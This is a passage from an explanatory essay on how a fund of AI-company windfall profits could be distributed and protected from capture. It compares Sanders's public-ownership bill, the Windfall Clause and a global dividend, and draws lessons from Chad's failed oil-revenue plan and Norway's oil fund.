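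The two plans also differ over control. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* that Altman told Sanders the public should have equity in AI companies but rejected the 50% figure. Sanders had chosen it to give the public decision-making power. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and publish its votes every quarter. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of the two chambers, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four members could belong to one party, and none could own stock in the companies. Congress would decide how to spend the payout.

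This gives Americans a clearer line of accountability than any of the 2020 sketches, but people elsewhere would have no part in it. The bill's findings describe AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence" and say that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go to people in the United States. A Malawian novelist whose books helped to train a model would receive nothing from the fund.

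It would also be unclear whether a signatory that paid a tax like this still owed its Clause payment. If the United States took an extra $500 billion from the company in the 2060 example, the company would owe nearly $1 trillion in total. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to define an acceptable tax in advance, so the independent global body they suggested would rule on a particular tax when a signatory petitioned it. The body would decide how much the company still had to pay the distributor, but it could not block the tax.

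The company would have a strong incentive to file that petition, and the taxing government might support it. The losers would be people in other countries, so the distributor would need a right to oppose the petition on their behalf. A sensible ruling might reduce the Clause payment only by the amount of the new tax that reached people abroad, so a tax spent entirely on Americans would not reduce the payment at all.

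### A dividend for everyone

The Windfall Trust organisation starts with the people national plans leave out. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* outlined a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share, with payments starting among the most economically vulnerable.

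Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the organisation, develops this into a proposal for a global dividend, in which a worldwide wealth fund would make regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities and expanding as the fund grew. Yelizarova sees the payments as a share of the proceeds that everyone has a claim to, rather than charity, because companies trained their systems on public data and centuries of shared knowledge. Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is probably insufficient, because companies can shift or hide profits, and suggests also raising money through equity stakes, taxes and charges on firms that automate large parts of their workforce.

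Yelizarova wants people to have a legal right to their share, and compares two existing schemes to show the difference such a right makes. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, but the state can reduce it. The dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in Sanders's bill. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments.

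For someone in extreme poverty, an enforceable right to $610 a year may be worth more than one vote in ten billion. But Yelizarova calls the institutional form "still experimental". The proposal would make everyone an owner, but the essay doesn't include a board, electorate or voting rule for choosing who manages their property. Someone would still have to decide where the poorest communities are, how quickly to expand beyond them, and how much to save for people not yet born.

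## What would keep the fund from being captured or misused?

Even if the paying company had no control over the distributor, many others would want influence over $488 billion a year. The government of the country where the distributor is based could seize the money or decide how it is spent. The managers could run the institution for their own benefit. Ministries, charities and contractors hoping for grants could lobby or bribe the managers.

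A host government could use legislation to redirect the fund's money. During a budget crisis, its parliament could require charities with offices in the country to spend half their money there, and local courts would enforce the law. A milder case of interference occurred in Pennsylvania in 2002, when a trust that supports a school for poor children planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor and obtained a court order against the sale. As Morrison recounts in *Enforcing the Duties of Nonprofit Fiduciaries* (2015), Fisher ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that the intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million.

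Managers can serve themselves without stealing, by raising their own pay, hiring more staff than they need, or holding on to money so that their jobs last longer. *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021) examines what happens to American foundations when their donors die. The timing of a death is largely chance, so a change afterwards probably comes from the loss of the donor's supervision. Overhead and payouts changed in ways that suggested the managers were working for their own comfort and security. An independent distributor would be deliberately designed to prevent donor supervision, so it would be in this position from the start.

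Bribing the fund's managers could be cheap for recipients. A construction firm that wanted a $2 billion hospital contract could offer a manager $20 million, only 1% of the contract's value. Most attempts would probably be less crude. A health ministry might hire a manager's former colleague as a lobbyist, or hint that the manager could have a well-paid advisory job after leaving the fund.

### The safeguards in the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund

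The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund has the most detailed safeguards of the three 2020 sketches. Experts in fields such as public health and economics would manage it, alone or in teams.

| Safeguard | Main threat | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several managers approve each grant | Bribery and self-dealing | Applicants can seek out the most pliable managers |
| Managers come from, and live in, different countries | Pressure from a host state | Governments can act together |
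| No manager approves grants that mainly benefit their own or host country | Favouritism towards a state | Managers can trade votes |
| Secret votes | Bribes and threats | Auditors cannot see who voted for a bad grant |
| Caps per country and per grant | Large losses from any kind of corruption | Some good projects are large |
| Removal procedures | Corrupt managers | A corrupt majority could remove honest colleagues |

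How well joint approval protects the fund depends heavily on how many managers must approve each grant. Suppose the fund has fifteen managers, each with a 10% chance of being open to a bribe. If any two can approve a grant, there is a 45% chance that at least two would take the money. If eight must approve it, the chance that at least eight would take the money is about one in 30,000. These odds hold only if the managers' weaknesses are unrelated, which would not be true if one government threatened several of them at once.

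O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting other managers veto suspicious grants if grants do not need a majority. A veto would make it harder to push a bad grant through, but a manager could also use it to hold up a good one. There is a 79% chance that at least one of the same fifteen managers would accept money to block a rival's project.

Spreading the managers across countries protects them from threats better than it protects the money from being taken. If they lived in Uruguay, Japan, Botswana and Norway, no single government could arrest them all, but whichever country held the fund's bank accounts could still freeze the money.

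The ban on favouring one's own country would also stop a manager from Malawi from approving a grant mainly for Malawi, even though that manager might know better than anyone which clinics there work. The manager could still give advice. Two managers could also evade the ban by agreeing to support each other's countries, although secret votes would make it hard for either to check that the other had kept the agreement.

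O'Keefe and colleagues compare the caps to the daily limit on a cash machine, which reduces what a thief can take with a stolen card. But the caps must be high enough for the fund to spend its money. If it concentrated on the 50 poorest countries, their caps would have to average nearly $10 billion a year. A flat cap, like equal shares for every state, would favour people in small countries, so a cap proportional to population would be fairer. Under the sketch, a large majority of managers could waive the limit for urgent grants, which would give recipients a strong reason to describe their projects as urgent.

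### Where the safeguards conflict

Secret votes make bribery less attractive, because a briber cannot check how a manager voted. The briber can respond by paying only if the grant is approved. Secrecy also conflicts with the 2020 report's recommendation for written reasons, since managers who sign an explanation of a decision reveal how they voted.

The fund could publish one explanation from the whole panel, including any objections but no names. It could also keep a sealed record of the votes, which a court could open when investigating a grant. The votes would then be less secret, but without the record it would be hard to prove which managers had taken bribes, and so to remove them.

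An endnote in the 2020 report suggests paying managers bonuses based on how much healthy life their projects produced per dollar over the previous two years, as estimated by an independent auditor. The fund would need to track which managers had chosen which projects. Managers would also have reason to lobby the auditor and to avoid research that might take ten years to produce benefits. Fixed salaries seem safer, even if they do less to reward good choices.

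The sketch does not specify who would remove a corrupt manager. An outside panel would be safer than a vote by the other managers, especially if the panel had to publish its evidence and let the accused manager reply.

### Who could sue?

Someone outside the distributor also needs the power to enforce its rules. In the United States, state attorneys general usually have this job. Morrison reported in 2015 that only twenty states had a charities division in the attorney general's office, and that even New York's active division had the resources to pursue only the worst cases. Most attorneys general are elected, and supervising charities wins them few votes. They would have even less reason to act against a global distributor, because most of the people it failed would live abroad.

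A lawsuit might not succeed even if someone brought it. Directors of an American nonprofit corporation generally breach their duty of care only through gross negligence, and courts presume they acted in good faith. Plaintiffs do better when they allege self-dealing, because the directors then have to prove the transaction was fair. Trustees generally have stricter duties than directors, which is a reason to organise the distributor as a trust.

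Some evidence suggests that charities behave better when their donors can sue them. *Valuing the Right to Sue* uses differences between state laws to compare private foundations whose donors could sue with those whose donors could not. On average, the right to sue substantially increased donations and reduced the share of expenses that went on administration. The effects were smaller and less certain among large charities that run their own programmes. A windfall distributor could not simply copy this arrangement, because its donor would be the company that signed the clause, and a right to sue would give that company back some of its influence.

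Geoffrey Manne proposed a different plaintiff in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* (1999). A charity or its founder would hire independent monitors and give them a contractual right to sue the managers for breaking the charity's rules. Manne expected competition between monitors to keep them honest. These monitors are the contract plaintiffs that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested for the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund.

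However, competing monitors have an incentive to please their customer, which would be the fund or its founder. Managers would be tempted to hire a lenient monitor, and so would a signatory that hoped to influence the fund. A panel of citizens chosen by lot could instead appoint the monitor for a single fixed term. The Clause could set the monitor's fee so that managers could not cut it in retaliation. At 0.01% of the 2060 payment, the fee would be about $49 million a year, enough for a large team of lawyers and accountants.

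*Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* cautions that supporters of tighter oversight assume charities hide a great deal of wrongdoing but lack the data to show it, and that new rules would burden honest charities too. This is a good argument against exposing every food bank to more lawsuits, but it is less persuasive against oversight of a distributor that could pay for a watchdog with one ten-thousandth of its income. The essay also recommends that courts approve any settlement an attorney general negotiates with a charity. Applying the same rule to a contract plaintiff would stop them from quietly settling a strong case for very little.

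Morrison would let beneficiaries sue, much as shareholders can sue directors on a company's behalf. Beneficiaries could then inspect a charity's books and seek to remove directors who misbehaved. The difficulty would be the number of lawsuits. If one in ten million of the fund's ten billion beneficiaries sued each year, it would face 1,000 lawsuits. A government that lost a grant could also pay for a lawsuit in a citizen's name.

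Beneficiaries could instead take complaints to the contract plaintiff first, and ask a court for permission to sue only if the contract plaintiff refused to act. The contract plaintiff could then handle most cases, but could not protect the managers by ignoring complaints.

### Several trusts, and who could cut one off

O'Keefe and colleagues would protect the Windfall Trust from seizure by dividing it into several trusts in different countries. If a government took control of one, payments to it would stop and a new trust elsewhere could replace it. With five equal trusts, a government that seized one would get at most about $98 billion of a year's payment, plus whatever that trust had saved. Monthly payments would reduce the new money at risk to about $8 billion at a time.

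Whoever could stop the payments would have great power over the trusts. The signatory could act fastest, but it could also threaten to cut off a trust that funded its critics. If the other trusts made the decision and shared the withheld money, they would have a conflict of interest, since each of the remaining four would gain about $24 billion a year. A court would be more impartial but might take years to rule.

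One solution is to let the contract plaintiff request a short freeze on payments to a trust. The signatory would pay into a neutral account while arbitrators from countries without a trust heard the case. If they did not confirm the freeze within, say, 90 days, the money would go to the trust. The freeze would offer little protection if the signatory's own government ordered it not to pay.

### What happened to Chad's oil money

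Chad tried several of these safeguards. In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance an oil pipeline from Chad through Cameroon to the coast, on condition that Chad used most of its oil revenue to reduce poverty. The oil companies were to pay Chad's direct revenue into a Citibank account in London, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. A 1999 law reserved 10% for future generations and most of the rest for priorities such as health and education. An oversight committee, with four of its nine members from civil society, reviewed the spending but had no enforcement powers.

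*The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, 2009) describes how the plan collapsed. Oil began to flow in 2003, earlier than expected, and prices rose sharply. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008. The government also faced armed rebels and wanted to spend more on security.

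On 29 December 2005, Chad changed the law to abolish the savings fund, take the $36 million in it, and make security a priority sector. President Déby ratified the changes in January 2006, as GlobalCapital reported in *No oil on troubled waters*. The World Bank froze withdrawals from the London account and suspended about $124 million in development funding, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006).

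At Chad's request, the oil companies temporarily stopped paying into the London account, after obtaining a waiver from the lenders. The Independent Evaluation Group mentioned unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened nationalisation. One person told the evaluators that the lockbox "turned out to be made of tissue paper". A signatory with staff or data centres in the host country could face similar threats, which is a good reason not to let signatories decide when to cut off a trust.

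In a new agreement in 2006, Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on priority sectors, but it spent only about 58% on them in 2007. In 2008 the government replaced every member of the oversight committee except the chair, without consulting the organisations they were supposed to represent. That September, Chad repaid $65.7 million in loans at the World Bank's request, and the Bank ended its support. The Bank acknowledged that the arrangements "were not working", in a statement reproduced by Climate Diplomacy in *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008).

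The plan still did some good. The Independent Evaluation Group thought Chad would probably have spent less on the priority sectors without the Bank. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of people with access to clean water rose from 34% to 48%. Chad also built 14 hospitals and 85 health centres, but most lacked the staff, equipment and medicines they needed. Spending on them still counted towards the plan's targets, which measured how much money went to each sector.

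The evaluators criticised the plan as too rigid, but concluded that no other design would have succeeded without the government's commitment. The government did keep one part of the original law, a 5% share of royalties for the oil-producing region. Despite some political interference, a committee that included local representatives spent this money comparatively well, mostly on projects such as markets, electricity and clean water.

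### Why Norway's fund has lasted

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990. The state pays its net petroleum income into the fund, the central bank invests the money abroad, and parliament must approve withdrawals. In an average year, the government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which it has estimated at 3% since 2017. The fund was worth roughly $2 trillion in late 2025, so 3% would be about $60 billion.

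Norway's 3% limit is a political guideline, not a law, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic in 2020. Chad wrote its savings rule into law, but the rule lasted only about two years after the oil began to flow.

*Confronting the Resource Curse* (Goldwyn and Clabough, 2020) emphasises that Norway was already a mature industrial democracy when it began looking for oil in the 1960s. Botswana had much less administrative capacity, but managed its diamond wealth well through the rule of law, openness and investment in people and infrastructure. Nauru became one of the world's richest countries during a phosphate boom in the 1970s, then spent heavily on foreign property and an underused airline, and by 2007 it was among the poorest.

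*Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources* (2001), by Jeffrey Davis and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, compared countries with and without resource funds, and its findings cast doubt on how much the funds themselves achieve. Governments with funds tended to keep their spending steadier when export earnings rose and fell, but some had done so before they set up a fund. Davis and his colleagues suspected that cautious governments were more likely to create funds, rather than that the funds had made them cautious.

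Regular payments to citizens may help create political support for a fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskans rejected using some of their oil fund's earnings to balance the state budget, a plan that many saw as a threat to their yearly dividend. Public support delayed cuts to the dividend, but politicians still made them in later years.

### How far the comparison goes

Chad's government owned the oil and could rewrite the law that governed the revenue. A government hosting one of several windfall trusts would have no similar claim to an AI company's payments, and could take control of only part of the money. Legal protections that failed in Chad might therefore work better for a body distributing windfall money.

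The political support for Norway's fund would be harder to reproduce. Norwegians can vote out a government that wastes their fund, but a farmer in Malawi has no vote in a foreign country whose government seizes a trust. Direct payments might give people everywhere a reason to defend the distributor, though $49 a year would be a much weaker one than an Alaskan dividend of $1,000 or more.

A distributor's income could also rise suddenly, as Chad's did. To prepare, the distributor could agree in advance to save part of the extra money until it had enough staff and auditors to spend it well.

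Chad's experience applies most directly to the distributor's grants to governments. A health ministry with plenty of other income could ignore a grant's conditions once it had the money. The distributor could pay in instalments and check that each new clinic had nurses and medicine before paying for the next one.
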